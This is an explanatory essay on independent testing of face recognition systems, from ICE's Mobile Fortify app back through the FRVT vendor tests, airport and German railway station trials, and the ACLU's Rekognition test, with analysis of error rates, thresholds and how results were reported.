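US immigration officers now use face recognition on a much larger scale, and the government again deployed it before publishing evidence that it works. Mobile Fortify is a phone app for officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. An officer photographs a person's face or fingerprints, and the phone sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBP's systems search government records and return possible matches with biographical details.

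The app went into operation on 20 May 2025, according to the *AI Use Case Inventory* of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees both agencies. The public learned of it a month later through a leaked email that told officers to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*).

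The government defends the app by saying that officers in the field often have little information and must consult several separate systems to find out who someone is. DHS expects the app to make this faster and more efficient. Searching large databases for a stranger's face is identification, although DHS calls the task "confirming individuals' identities", which sounds like verification. A faster search does not help if it returns the wrong person, and the department gave no error rate in its entry for ICE.

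In January 2026, eight months after the launch, the same entry listed the testing due before deployment as still in progress. The impact assessment, the independent review, the fail-safe and the appeal process were also unfinished. ICE had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models itself, because CBP owns them. CBP or its supplier, the Japanese company NEC, may have had test results, but those results would not show how well the app performs when ICE officers use it on a street.

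In one known failure, the app returned two different wrong names for a woman whom officers scanned during an immigration raid, according to a CBP official's testimony described in 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE had called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. One case is enough to refute that claim, though it cannot establish how often the app errs.

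Unlike Tampa, the federal government had a deadline and a stopping rule. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI system, a category that included Mobile Fortify, if it lacked the required safeguards on 3 April 2026. DHS did not post its updated inventory until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The update generally filled in the missing information on high-impact systems, so the January entry may no longer describe Mobile Fortify's status. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, asked what had been happening with such systems between April and July. The rule also requires safeguards and testing in general terms, whereas a buyer's claim would set a limit on errors.

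Officers started using the app before the paperwork was finished. By one estimate, ICE had used it more than 100,000 times by February 2026, according to a Wired investigation quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. In June, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify Immigration Status* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give a second app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) found that some local police already had access to an ICE face recognition app that month.

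## Having someone other than the seller run the test

Once a buyer has written down what a system must do, someone has to test whether it does. The seller benefits if the system passes, and most buyers have neither the photographs nor the expertise to test it well. By 2001 the US government had spent several years developing independent tests, and had already used them on Visionics, the company whose software Tampa's police were about to switch on.

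### From FERET to a three-step method

The method grew out of FERET, a face recognition programme that a counterdrug office in the Department of Defense started in 1993. The office paid for research, collected photographs and compared the resulting algorithms. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001), the collection held 14,126 images of 1,199 people. The office released about a third of it to researchers and withheld the rest. Developers who have seen the test images can tune their software to them, and a high score is then poor evidence of how the software will handle other faces.

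In 1998, staff at a Navy centre in Crane, Indiana, tested one company's product for the entrance to a federal building. They ran the machine themselves, varied its settings and never explained their method to the vendor. When the vendor got the machine back, it looked at the last settings and complained that Crane had not tested the system at its best. It offered to repeat the test with its own data and plan, and to write a report that the government could use instead of Crane's. The government declined because it had already cancelled the project. After this failed trial, the office concluded that it should publish its plan beforehand and supervise the test, but that the vendor's own staff should set up and run the machine, so a vendor could no longer blame a poor result on the operator.

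In February 2000, Jonathon Phillips, who had run FERET's technical work, and three colleagues published general rules for such tests. The tester should gain nothing if one product beats another. The images must be new to the systems, and the tester must publish the procedure so that others can repeat it. The test should also be neither so easy nor so hard that all the products score alike.

The method has three steps. First, a technology test on stored images shows which products are promising. The buyer then invites the vendors of a few of these products to a scenario test, and each brings its own camera. Finally, the best product goes through a long operational test before the buyer pays for a complete system. This order saves money because only the last few products need the slow and expensive tests.

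The organisers had a stake in face recognition, though not in which vendor won. The counterdrug office had funded research behind many of the commercial products. Phillips had also become manager of a $50 million programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on identifying people at a distance, and Visionics was taking part in it by February 2001. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the scores. The same software scored every vendor, and the vendors had checked it beforehand and found no errors. But a city deciding whether to use face recognition at all, not just which product to buy, has reason to want a tester without such ties.

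### Who entered the 2000 test

By 2000, dozens of face recognition products were on sale, and government agencies kept asking which ones worked. The organisers announced the Face Recognition Vendor Test on 11 February and e-mailed 24 companies. Eight signed up by the deadline in March, and five took the test at Crane in May and June.

The appendices to *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000* (Blackburn, Phillips and Bone, 2001) reprint the terms that each vendor signed. The government paid the vendors nothing and did not promise to buy anything. Only products on sale in the United States could enter, so that readers could buy what the organisers had tested. Each vendor had to supply a description of its system and an itemised price list, which the organisers published with the results. They asked for "no salesman language" in the description. A vendor that quoted its results in product literature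 had to state that they were not a government endorsement and link to the full report.

In return, the vendors got publicity and a chance to impress a large customer. The sponsoring agencies said the results would be a major factor in their future purchases.

Lau Technologies listed its basic surveillance software at $1,000, while Visionics listed prices from $9,995 to $24,995, depending on the size of the database. The organisers tested eTrue's system even though the company listed only the cost of its computer and camera and refused to give a price for its software, because it negotiated with each customer.

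In the main part of the test, each vendor received 13,872 images of 1,462 people and had 72 hours to compare every image with every other, more than 192 million comparisons in all. The vendors had seen fewer than 20 sample images in advance. They received the rest at Crane, and the organisers wiped the vendors' disks afterwards. The organisers scored the vendors only on images collected since the last FERET evaluation, so that companies with FERET experience would have no advantage. A shorter live test imitated a door with a camera, which three subjects approached from various distances.

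Two of the five vendors ran out of time. Banque-Tec, an Australian company, got through about 9,000 images and eTrue about 4,000. The organisers considered six ways of handling this and chose to publish image scores only for Visionics, Lau and the German company C-VIS, which had finished. They worried that people would accuse the slower vendors of gaining accuracy by taking more time over each comparison, although the data did not support that accusation.

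Michael Kuperstein, eTrue's chairman, complained that the test mostly measured the accuracy of fast algorithms. A slower algorithm with a tenth of the errors would not have appeared in the results, even though a locked door needs only one comparison at a time. The criticism is fair for doors but weaker for searches of large databases. The organisers also had some reason to think the task was manageable, because their own baseline software had processed 10,000 images in six and a half hours on an ordinary 1998 computer. But an independent tester still decides which results the public sees. The organisers had partial results for eTrue and, according to Kuperstein, did not share them even with the company.

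### The vendor that wrote to its rivals

The first company signed up within two days of the announcement. It then told an industry mailing list that its entry was provisional, in case the test was not hard enough. It regarded FERET "with enormous skepticism" because the earlier tests had been too easy.

A few weeks later the company raised different objections. It worried that companies that had seen FERET images would have an unfair advantage, although the organisers were using only unreleased images and the company's own representative had a copy of the released set. It called the live test unfair because the subjects could not behave identically for every vendor. It asked how many of the faces would be very small, since its system gave no score for those. It also asked why the organisers tested recognition separately from use, when a buyer would want to know which system worked best on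 real images.

The last question was a good one. The organisers answered that the image test measured the general state of the technology, and they advised anyone with a specific use in mind to test products under those conditions. The company wanted a narrower test that would only rank the vendors. The organisers refused because such a ranking would help only buyers whose plans matched the test exactly, and the company withdrew.

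The organisers replied to the company's letter and defended their method. They learned only much later that the company had also sent the letter to every other participant, so the other vendors had read the attack on the test but not the reply. Two more companies withdrew within 36 hours. One gave no reason, and the other said it needed its staff for a government contract but rejoined six days later. Another company had already left because it thought its product was not ready.

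Blackburn and colleagues suspected that the letter had contributed to the two later withdrawals. Their only evidence is the timing, and a company busy with a contract may have withdrawn for that reason alone. They still concluded that organisers should conduct all discussions with outsiders in public. They had already posted the vendors' questions and their own answers on a website for all participants, and had discouraged telephone calls, but the exchange about the withdrawal, where a public answer mattered most, was not public.

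### What the scores showed

In its published comments on the results, Visionics averaged the three vendors' scores in a table. The percentages below are the share of genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) that each system accepted at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

| What differed between the photographs | Visionics | Lau | C-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film or digital camera | 96.5% | 88% | 33.5% |
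| Facial expression | 92.5% | 72% | 21% |
| Resolution | 90.5% | 67% | 17% |
| Lighting | 71% | 55% | 11% |
| Time, about a year apart | 32% | 22% | 2% |
| Distance from the camera | 12% | 12% | 1% |
| Angle of the head, about 45 degrees | 12% | 2% | 2% |

A salesperson could truthfully quote the 96.5% score, which comes from pairs of pictures mostly taken within a few tenths of a second of each other, one on film and one with a digital camera. The same software missed 68% of genuine pairs when the pictures were taken a year apart, and 88% when the distance changed. Visionics also listed its lead over its rivals in percentages, presenting its 12% for turned heads as a 500% gain over Lau's 2%.

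In the distance test, the software had to match a person filmed in a hallway to photographs of 185 people. Visionics's software ranked the right person first 33% of the time at two metres, 9% at three metres and 1% at five metres. Guessing would succeed about 0.5% of the time. Tampa's operators could zoom in, so these figures do not apply directly to Ybor City, but zooming in does not solve the problems of old police photographs or faces turned away from the camera.

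In the live test, the vendors first had to work from old badge photographs of 160 people, including the three test subjects. When the software had to pick out the subject from all 160, Visionics succeeded in 16 of 52 attempts and the other four vendors in none. The vendors then took their own photographs of the three subjects in the test room. With these, Lau succeeded in 49 of 52 attempts, C-VIS in 48 and Visionics in 30. The numbers are rough because there were only three subjects, but the difference between the two conditions is too large to be chance. Blackburn and colleagues advised users to photograph people with the system itself, at the place where it will operate. The police cannot do this with fugitives, so a watchlist has to rely on existing photographs, which gave the worse results in this test.

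The vendors drew very different conclusions from the same results. C-VIS wrote that fully automatic systems were not yet commercially viable where the stored picture and the new one came from different cameras, as when police compare mugshots with surveillance video. This conclusion suited C-VIS, whose recognition scores were the lowest and whose main product recorded faces for people to look through. Lau, which had recognised nobody from the old badge photographs, wrote that automatic surveillance could be "successfully deployed". It cited its demonstration at the Super Bowl in Tampa a few weeks earlier, which had led to no arrests.

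In *FRVT 2000 Evaluation Report*, an overview released before the full results, Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2000) warned against reading the test as a buyer's guide. They wanted readers to find the experiments closest to their own problem, ignore the others and use the results to design their own test. They also called quoted performance figures "virtually useless" to anyone who did not know how the tester obtained them.

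### Visionics and the "anomalies"

Visionics pointed out that it had come first in six of the seven categories, all but distance. It asked readers to treat its distance result and some of its slow times in the live test as "anomalies" rather than signs that its technology had failed. It wrote that the rules had forced it to use a single off-the-shelf product for every task, and that for the image test it had chosen software meant for searching databases of identity photographs.

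Visionics attributed the distance scores to the way its database software finds faces. The software looks for one face in each picture and treats the strongest signal as that face. Visionics believed that in poor video frames the software had often picked out something that was not a face and compared that with the stored photographs. The company's surveillance product looks for several faces at once and, with real video, can also use movement to find them. Visionics was confident that this product would have done much better.

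The technical part of this is plausible. If the software was comparing bits of background with faces, we would expect scores close to guessing. The same software did well on clear pictures that the organisers had shrunk until the eyes were only 15 pixels apart, so small faces alone were not the problem. Visionics was also right that still frames are an incomplete test of a product that normally gets many frames of the same person.

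The complaint about the rules is much weaker. The organisers let each vendor enter two systems if it could show a clear difference between them. Before the test, they had also told the vendors that it would measure recognition "at a distance" and given them a sample picture with a very small face. By its own account, Visionics brought the wrong product to both halves of the test. It did use its surveillance product in the live test, but blamed its slow times there on the product being designed for surveillance and not for doors.

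Visionics also approved of testing face finding and face recognition together, because almost every practical system needs both. On that view, software that cannot find a face has failed, whatever the cause.

The choice of product also doesn't explain the 32% score for photographs taken a year apart. Visionics responded to this point separately, saying that it advises customers to store five pictures of each person and let the system update them over time. This is sensible advice for an office door, but police can't count on a wanted person to provide new pictures.

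Even if Visionics was entirely right about distance, its reply removed some unfavourable evidence without showing that the surveillance product would have done better. The organisers had tried that product only in the live test, with three people who stood or walked within 12 feet (3.7 metres) of the camera. If the seller has to prove that a product works, Visionics had not yet done so. The obvious next step was to test the surveillance product on video of many more people.

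Blackburn and colleagues' report on the government's test is dated 16 February 2001. Tampa's police switched on Visionics' software a little over four months later. The ACLU and Visionics both cited the test, in which the software had beaten its competitors but missed most people under conditions that are common on a street.

### The larger test of 2002

The 2000 test was too small to answer some important questions, because most of its experiments used photographs of about 100 to 230 people, far fewer than a police or visa database holds. The organisers had not recorded the ages of the people in the new photographs, so they could not report whether the software worked worse for some age groups. They also acknowledged that they had not compared the photo collection with the US population and did not consider it free of bias.

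A second vendor test, in the summer of 2002, used 121,589 images of 37,437 people. Ten companies took part, and NIST published the results in March 2003. With good indoor lighting, the best systems accepted about 90% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1%. Outdoors, the best result fell to about 50%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in Visionics' table, because the false match rate in the 2002 figures is ten times as high.

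The larger collection also let the organisers measure how accuracy changed as the database grew. The best system put the right person first in 85% of searches among 800 people and in 73% of searches among all 37,437. Each doubling of the database lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. Accuracy also fell as watchlists grew. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best system detected and correctly identified 77% of the people on a list of 25, but only 56% of those on a list of 3,000. At that false alarm rate, a crowd of 100,000 people would set off about 1,000 false alarms.

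The top systems' identification rates were six to nine percentage points higher for men than for women. They identified 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of those aged 38 to 42. A police force that bought a system after March 2003 could therefore have known that the system's error rates would probably differ between groups. It could have asked the vendor for separate figures for each group, though no rule required it to.

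### What a voluntary test can require

A voluntary test can bind the companies that enter it. Once Visionics had signed the form and run its software, it could not keep its 12% figure out of the published results and could only dispute it in an appendix. The condition on advertising also bound companies, because it gave customers who saw a flattering number a way to find the full report.

The organisers had no such leverage over anyone else. Of the 24 companies they e-mailed, 19 did not take the test, and Blackburn and colleagues do not name the ones that withdrew. Companies that expect a bad score have the most reason to stay away, so the published results may make the whole market look better than it was. Because the vendors were paying their own costs, the organisers thought it unfair to ask them for the weeks of live trials that a full scenario test would have needed.

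A company that does enter can choose which product to bring, and can later say that the product has since improved. Visionics wrote that it released significant enhancements every one or two quarters. About nine months passed between its week at Crane and the publication of the results, so the tested version may have been up to three releases old by then. In the meantime, Visionics had developed new algorithms for finding and recognising faces. These may have been better, but only another test could have shown it, and the company did not have to take one. NIST's later programmes reduce this delay by letting vendors submit new algorithms at any time.

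A voluntary test also requires nothing of buyers. The organisers did the first step of their method well and started the second, but left the rest to whoever wanted to use the technology. A police department could skip both remaining steps, or accept a free system without reading the results.

Buyers can require independent testing themselves. A city could announce that it will consider only products with a published independent score, for the version on offer and on images like its own. A vendor could still refuse the test, but it would lose the sale. Such a rule would favour companies that can afford the staff, travel and fast computers, and it would need a tester with enough capacity. At one week per vendor, as in 2000, Crane would have needed almost six months to test all 24 companies.

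## Testing the system where it will be used

A good score on stored photographs is enough reason to try a product but not to buy it. The American testers' three-step method ended with a long trial at the buyer's own site. After the September 11 attacks, several US airports tried face recognition at their security checkpoints, and German police later tried it at two railway stations. At four of the five sites below, the organisers put volunteers on the watchlist and counted how often the cameras recognised them.

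| Site | Who ran the trial | Volunteers | How the results came out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach airport, 2002 | County airports department | 15 | ACLU records request | Declined the system |
| Logan airport, Boston, 2002 | Airport agency; an outside contractor wrote the report | 40 | ACLU records request, over a year later | Rejected the system |
| Fresno airport, 2001–2002 | A private contractor | Unknown | No figures came out | Changed supplier |
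| Mainz station, 2006–2007 | Federal Criminal Police Office | 200 | The police published them | Advised against use |
| Südkreuz station, Berlin, 2017–2018 | Federal Police | 312 in the first half | The interior ministry published them | No adoption for the time being |

### Palm Beach and the planted volunteers

Visionics, Tampa's supplier, offered to lend Palm Beach airport its cameras and software for 30 days. Equipping all six metal detectors would have cost about $360,000, according to HeraldNet's *Airport's cameras to scan for suspects*. The plan was to compare every passenger's face with those of about 800 terrorist suspects.

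Palm Beach County Department of Airports' *Facial Recognition System Test (Phase I) Summary* (2002) covers the first four weeks of a trial in which 15 employees walked through one checkpoint while software compared faces with 250 photographs. The software recognised the employees in 455 of 958 attempts, or 47%. Glasses, head movement and turning the head by 15 to 30 degrees caused problems. The employees were not trying to avoid recognition, so the software would probably have recognised a fugitive less often.

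The system also raised 3,455 alarms, of which 2,374 (69%) were correct and 1,081 were false, but volunteers planted by the airport set off the correct ones. One walk through the checkpoint could trigger several alarms, and each volunteer's attempt produced about 2.5 correct ones on average. The table below keeps that average and the number of false alarms fixed, and changes only how often someone on the watchlist walks through.

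| Passes by people on the watchlist in four weeks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 958 (the trial) | 2,374 | 1,081 | 69% |
| 28 (one a day) | 69 | 1,081 | 6% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1,081 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,081 | 0% |

The volunteers made up less than 1% of the traffic, so there would have been about as many false alarms without them. The 69% therefore depends mostly on how often the airport sent its employees past the cameras.

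The airport's false alarm rate of about 0.4% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of face captures, not people. The cameras captured about 10,000 faces a day from about 5,000 people, so there were roughly 40 false alarms a day, or two or three an hour, affecting up to 0.8% of the people who passed.

The airport declined the system. Administrators had concluded that staff would work a lot of overtime handling more than fifty false alarms a day, according to The Register's *Face recognition kit fails in Fla airport*. The airport's own data imply a somewhat lower number, and a guard who needs a minute per alarm could clear 40 in less than an hour. The misses were a better reason to decline, since the system failed to recognise cooperative people more than half the time.

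### Logan's missing number

Logan airport, where 10 of the 19 September 11 hijackers had boarded, tested systems from Visionics and Viisage between January and April 2002. Forty employees supplied photographs and then walked through checkpoints in two terminals. The systems detected them 153 times and missed them 96 times, according to Willing's *Airport anti-terror systems flub tests*. Kiosk Marketplace's *ACLU* (2003), which draws on the Boston Globe, gives 95 misses. Both counts put the miss rate at about 38% or 39%.

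The accounts disagree much more about false alarms. The contractor who wrote the airport's report called the number of false positives "excessive", in a passage the ACLU quoted, and found the operator's work so strenuous that each workstation needed at least two people. Yet Kiosk Marketplace mentions only three false matches in three months, too few to make the work strenuous. Perhaps in those three cases the software mistook a volunteer for someone else, and the report counted alarms on ordinary passengers separately. Neither account explains the figure or gives the number of passengers scanned, so Logan's false alarm rate remains unknown.

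One of the two systems started with photographs that were "blurred and difficult to process". The contractor thought these distorted the results, and the testers replaced them with better ones. This was a sensible way to test the software at its best. But Barry Steinhardt of the ACLU pointed out that the authorities may have only blurred pictures of a terrorist, so the first set may have been the more realistic test.

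The airport agency, Massport, rejected face recognition in the summer of 2002 but did not publish the contractor's report, which was finished that July. The ACLU requested the report, which carried a warning that it contained sensitive security information, under the state's public records law, and Massport at first refused. Massport then consulted the federal Transportation Security Administration, which did not object to its release, and the ACLU made the report public in September 2003. By then, other airports and police forces had gone more than a year without Logan's results.

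### Fresno changes supplier

Fresno's airport in California installed Viisage's system in October 2001 and had removed it by 1 February 2002. It switched to Visionics' system, which an airport spokeswoman said had "a higher accuracy rate". The Los Angeles Times' *Airport Switches Face-Recognition Systems Over Accuracy Concerns* reports that Ron Cadle of Pelco, the contractor running the trial, declined to give any figures. Visionics' accuracy could still have been poor, as Palm Beach found when it used the company's product that spring.

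Viisage's chief executive, Tom Colatosti, learned of the removal from a reporter months later and said he was "stunned". Cadle said he had told the company orally but did not say whom. Three weeks after the removal, Vision Systems Design's *Logan International Airport becomes third airport in the nation with operational face-recognition* (2002) still listed Fresno among the airports using Viisage's technology. A buyer who took that list as a recommendation would have been relying on an airport that had already removed the system.

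### What the vendors answered

Identix, which had merged with Visionics in 2002, said Logan's test was not a fair measure of its technology. Its spokesman argued that the software was far better suited to one-to-one comparisons, such as checking a traveller against a passport photograph. Security Sales & Integration's *Facial Recognition Fails Airport Test* also reported that systems had scored more than 90% on such comparisons in a government test in 2002.

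This figure comes from an easier task, and it holds only for good indoor lighting and a false match rate of 1%. At that rate, a passport check would let through about one impostor in a hundred. But at Palm Beach the software compared each face with 250 photographs. If we treat the comparisons as independent, a false match rate of 1% would have set off a false alarm for 92% of innocent passengers, or 33% with a list of only 40 photographs. To avoid this, an airport would have to raise the match threshold, and the software would then miss more of the people on the list.

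The relevant results for an airport checkpoint were the same test's watchlist scores, which were well below 90% even for a list of 25 people.

Identix was right that a poor result at Logan did not rule out face recognition for passports, and the US State Department kept its passport plans. But Visionics had offered its system to Palm Beach for finding terrorists at a checkpoint, and a company that offers a product for one task can't reasonably dismiss a test of that task as unfair. Viisage's new chief executive, Bernard Bailey, was more candid, telling the Boston Globe that airports were not the best use of the technology and that the hype "got way ahead of the capabilities of it".

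In May 2002, Visionics responded to the Palm Beach results by saying that a human operator could easily clear false alarms by looking at the pictures, and accused "special interests" of making misleading statements. Steinhardt, in *ACLU Says Manufacturer is Blaming the Messenger for Failure of Face-Recognition Technology*, replied that an operator could not quickly release someone who merely resembled a suspect. He also took the statement as an admission that the software was no better than people at identifying faces.

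The vendor's argument is plausible for 40 alarms a day, many of them obviously wrong, but Logan's contractor found checking alarms exhausting. None of the published airport figures show how often operators correctly dismissed false alarms, or how often they let through someone the software had correctly flagged. Operators also can't correct the software's misses, because a miss raises no alarm for them to check.

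### How far to trust the ACLU

The ACLU was not a neutral judge of these trials, since it had urged Logan to reconsider its plans before the trial there began. In the ACLU's *Flaws in Face-Recognition at Palm Beach Airport* (2002), Steinhardt called the system "less accurate than a coin toss". The comparison is unfair because a coin toss would flag half of the volunteers and half of everyone else, whereas the software flagged 47% of the volunteers' passes and less than 1% of the other people. The ACLU also wrote that subjects had to be "perfectly still", but the airport had reported only that head movement had a significant effect.

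But the numbers came from the airports, and the ACLU posted the Palm Beach summary online, where anyone could check it. Steinhardt invited Visionics to publish any more favorable independent findings. If the ACLU had selected only the bad results, the company could have shown this by releasing the good ones.

### Mainz

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) tested face recognition at Mainz station from October 2006 to January 2007. Three systems were used to find 200 volunteer commuters among the about 23,000 people who passed a staircase each day. RFID Journal's *Germany's BKA Uses RFID to Test Criminal-ID Software* (2006) describes the use of radio tags in the trial. Such tags can show when a volunteer passes, so testers can count misses as well as hits.

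The systems recognised the volunteers about 30% of the time on average, according to Schnober's *In die nächste Dimension* (2007). The BKA's president, Jörg Ziercke, considered this too low and advised the interior ministry against using the systems on the market. The BKA concluded that the technology was unfit for deployment, according to a German news report quoted in Shostack + Friends' *German Biometric Trials* (2007).

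The BKA's final report was more optimistic. *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, a summary on the European Crime Prevention Network's website, states that real operations could achieve more than 60% "without any great time and effort", at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The systems averaged 30% at the station, and the 60% figure is partly a forecast about better conditions. The manufacturers made a similar case. Cognitec, which had supplied one of the systems, said that lenses that coped better with changing light would have improved the results considerably. That may be true, but Cognitec would have had to show it in another trial.

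Even at the 0.1% rate, the systems would have wrongly flagged about 23 people a day at Mainz. If one wanted person passed each day and the system caught 60% of them, only about one alarm in 40 would be right. The BKA therefore wanted a person to check every match. But the check has to be fast. The BKA warned that within a minute, someone in a public place can get so far away that officers may not find them again.

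Schnober suspected that Ziercke had rejected the existing systems partly to win support for research on three-dimensional face recognition, in which the BKA was taking part. The article offers no direct evidence for this. Whatever the motive, Ziercke's office recommended against a technology it would probably have used itself. The ACLU welcomed the decision. It had not seen a false alarm rate but thought it "a fair assumption that it was too high", whereas the BKA considered a rate of 0.1% manageable.

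### Two readings of Südkreuz

Ten years later, the German Federal Police tested three newer systems at Berlin's Südkreuz station, using cameras that covered an entrance, an exit and an escalator. Volunteers carried transponders that recorded when they passed. Each volunteer received a €25 gift card, and those who passed most often could win prizes such as an Apple Watch (Eireiner 2020, *Imminent dystopia*).

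For the first six months, the watchlist held good photographs that the volunteers had provided. DW's *Facial recognition surveillance test extended* reports that the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, then extended the trial because police often have only poor pictures of the people they are looking for. For the second half, the police used pictures of the volunteers from the station's surveillance cameras.

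The ministry announced in October 2018 that the systems recognised 80% of the volunteers and wrongly flagged only one person in 1,000. De Maizière's successor, Horst Seehofer, said that "broad implementation is now possible" (DW, *German controversy over video surveillance*, 2019). The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, called the results unconvincing and deliberately embellished.

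They disagreed mainly about whether to judge the three systems separately or together. Each system alone had a hit rate below 80%. Eireiner reports hit rates from 12% to 65.8% in the first half, while opposition members of parliament put the average of the single systems at 68.5%. These figures can't describe the same measurement, because an average can't be higher than the best result. The 80% came from combining the systems and counting an alarm from any one of them. This rule catches more wanted people but also adds up the systems' false alarms. The police also calculated results for a stricter rule that required all three systems to agree.

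The rates in the first three rows below come from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), which contains MPs' questions and the government's answers. The last column applies each rate to the 26,000 people the test cameras captured on an average day.

| Result | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms a day |
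|---|---|---|---|
| First half, systems combined | 76.7% | 0.67% | 174 |
| Second half, any system raises the alarm | over 80% | 0.34% | 88 |
| Second half, all three systems must agree | about 67% | 0.00018% | one in three weeks |
| The ministry's announcement | 80% | 0.1% | 26 |

No result from the trial matches both of the ministry's figures. The combination that reached 80% had more than three times the announced false alarm rate, so the ministry seems to have paired numbers from different settings. The Chaos Computer Club's complaint was justified on this point. Combining three products is a legitimate design only if the police intend to buy and run all three, and the government told parliament it had no estimate of the cost.

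The critics' estimate of about 600 false alarms a day was also unreliable. The MPs calculated it by applying the 0.67% rate to 90,000 daily station users, and AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* later repeated it. The calculation assumes that every user walked past a test camera, but most did not. The estimate could be realistic if the police covered the whole station.

Both sides paid surprisingly little attention to the strict rule. If one wanted person a day walked past the cameras, more than 90% of the alarms under this rule would be right, which is far better than anything at Mainz or Palm Beach. However, the false alarm rate of 0.00018% is uncertain because it is based on only about four false alarms in the two million passes that the police checked. The watchlist pictures also came from the same station as the live video. The government thought this did not affect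 the test, because other stations have similar cameras. But in the American test of 2000, several systems did much better with photographs taken in the test room than with older badge pictures. The police could have settled this by using pictures from another station.

The government relied on officers to spot false alarms before anyone came to harm, but told parliament that this check "was not part of the test". It also gave no error rates by skin colour. It said the volunteers were representative of the station's passengers, but that doesn't show whether the software was equally accurate for different groups.

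In January 2020 the ministry announced that it would not introduce face recognition at stations and airports for the time being. Eireiner thinks public criticism may have contributed to this decision. Germany also lacked a clear legal basis for such systems, so we cannot tell from the decision which reading of the results the ministry finally accepted.

### What to settle before a site trial

According to Eireiner, the ministry had not specified before the Südkreuz trial what would count as success. A buyer that sets limits on misses and false alarms should also require a single configuration to meet both limits. If that configuration includes three products, the price should cover all three.

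The organisers also have to decide what to count. Palm Beach reported attempts, face captures and alarms, which cannot simply be divided by one another. One person walking past once is a better unit, because that is the event a guard has to deal with. The organisers should use transponders or a similar method to record every pass by a volunteer, including those on which the software never found a face. They should base any reported share of correct alarms on a realistic number of wanted people, not on the number of volunteers in the test.

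Watchlist photographs should be as old and as low in quality as the ones the police actually have, and should come from cameras other than the ones being tested. If the testers replace the photographs halfway through, as happened at Logan, they should restart the count and publish the results from before and after the change.

A trial needs many volunteers as well as many attempts. Palm Beach's 958 attempts came from only 15 people, so one employee whose glasses interfered with recognition could have changed the result by several percentage points. In the worst case, the software always recognises some people and never recognises others. The margin of error on a hit rate near 50% is then about 25 percentage points with 15 volunteers, about 11 with 84, which the German police considered the minimum, and 6 with 312. Some volunteers should wear caps or look down at their phones, and there must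 be enough volunteers from each major group to calculate separate error rates.

If people defend a system by saying that operators will catch its mistakes, the trial has to include the operators. The organisers can record how many false alarms the operators clear and how many correct alerts they dismiss. They can also record how long each decision takes, because at a station like Mainz a correct decision after two minutes may be too late.

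Finally, the contract should name someone other than the vendor or the future user to analyse the data, and set a date for publishing the results, whether they are good or bad. The vendor should also receive them, so that it can't claim ignorance as Viisage did over Fresno. The totals rarely need to be secret, even if an agency may have good reasons to withhold camera positions. Massport's report carried a security warning, but the federal agency responsible for airport security still allowed its release.

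## Agreeing on the threshold and the error rate in advance

The German interior ministry's two figures for Südkreuz were misleading because no single setting of the system seems to have produced both. Correct figures can also mislead, as they did in the 2018 dispute over software that Amazon sold to American police and the 2019 dispute over police cameras in London. In neither dispute had the two sides agreed beforehand on a threshold or on what to divide the errors by.

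### Twenty-eight members of Congress

Rekognition is an Amazon online service that compares faces. In a July 2018 test that cost $12.33, the ACLU's Northern California branch used it to search 25,000 public arrest photographs for every member of Congress. The software matched 28 of the 535 members with someone else who had been arrested, according to *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). The ACLU had left the threshold at Amazon's default of 80 out of 100.

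Twenty-eight false matches in 535 searches is a false alarm rate of 5.2% per search, which is the figure an officer needs when searching a whole file for one face. The error rate per comparison is far lower. The software compared more than 13 million pairs of faces, so if each of the 28 members matched only one photograph, about one comparison in 480,000 was wrong.

People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. The false match rate was roughly 10% for members of colour and 4% for the others. If the true rates were equal, an imbalance this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

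Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's machine learning services, replied the next day in *Thoughts on Machine Learning Accuracy* (Wood, 2018). He argued that the default threshold of 80% suited many general uses but not policing. Amazon advised police to use 99% and to treat a match as only one piece of evidence. Wood also reported that Amazon had run a similar search at 99% against a larger collection of faces and found no false matches.

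Amazon was right that a higher threshold reduces false matches, and its larger collection made the search harder. But the company was testing its own product on different photographs, and it did not report how many correct matches police would lose at a 99% threshold. The ACLU's test could not measure that loss either, because the ACLU searched for people who were presumably not in the arrest file. Every match was therefore false, so the test also could not measure what share of police matches would be correct.

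Police also need to convert Amazon's later figures before they can use them. *Rekognition face matching*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, cites an outside laboratory's test with clear, well-lit photographs and a threshold of 95. In the worst-scoring of six demographic groups, the software rejected 99.99988% of pairs of strangers, which is about one false match in 830,000 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, about 3% of searches through 25,000 arrest photographs would still produce a false match.

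### Who should answer for a default

The ACLU replied that Amazon set the same default for every customer and made no effort to ask what they were using the software for. Amazon's website also showed an 80% setting for verifying users by their faces. The ACLU concluded that the company had "effectively admitted that its product is dangerous out of the box".

*About-Face*, by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces how Amazon's advice to police changed. Before the ACLU's test, Amazon had published an example of police use with an 85% threshold. After the test, a spokesperson told reporters that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%, and Wood's post then put the figure at 99%.

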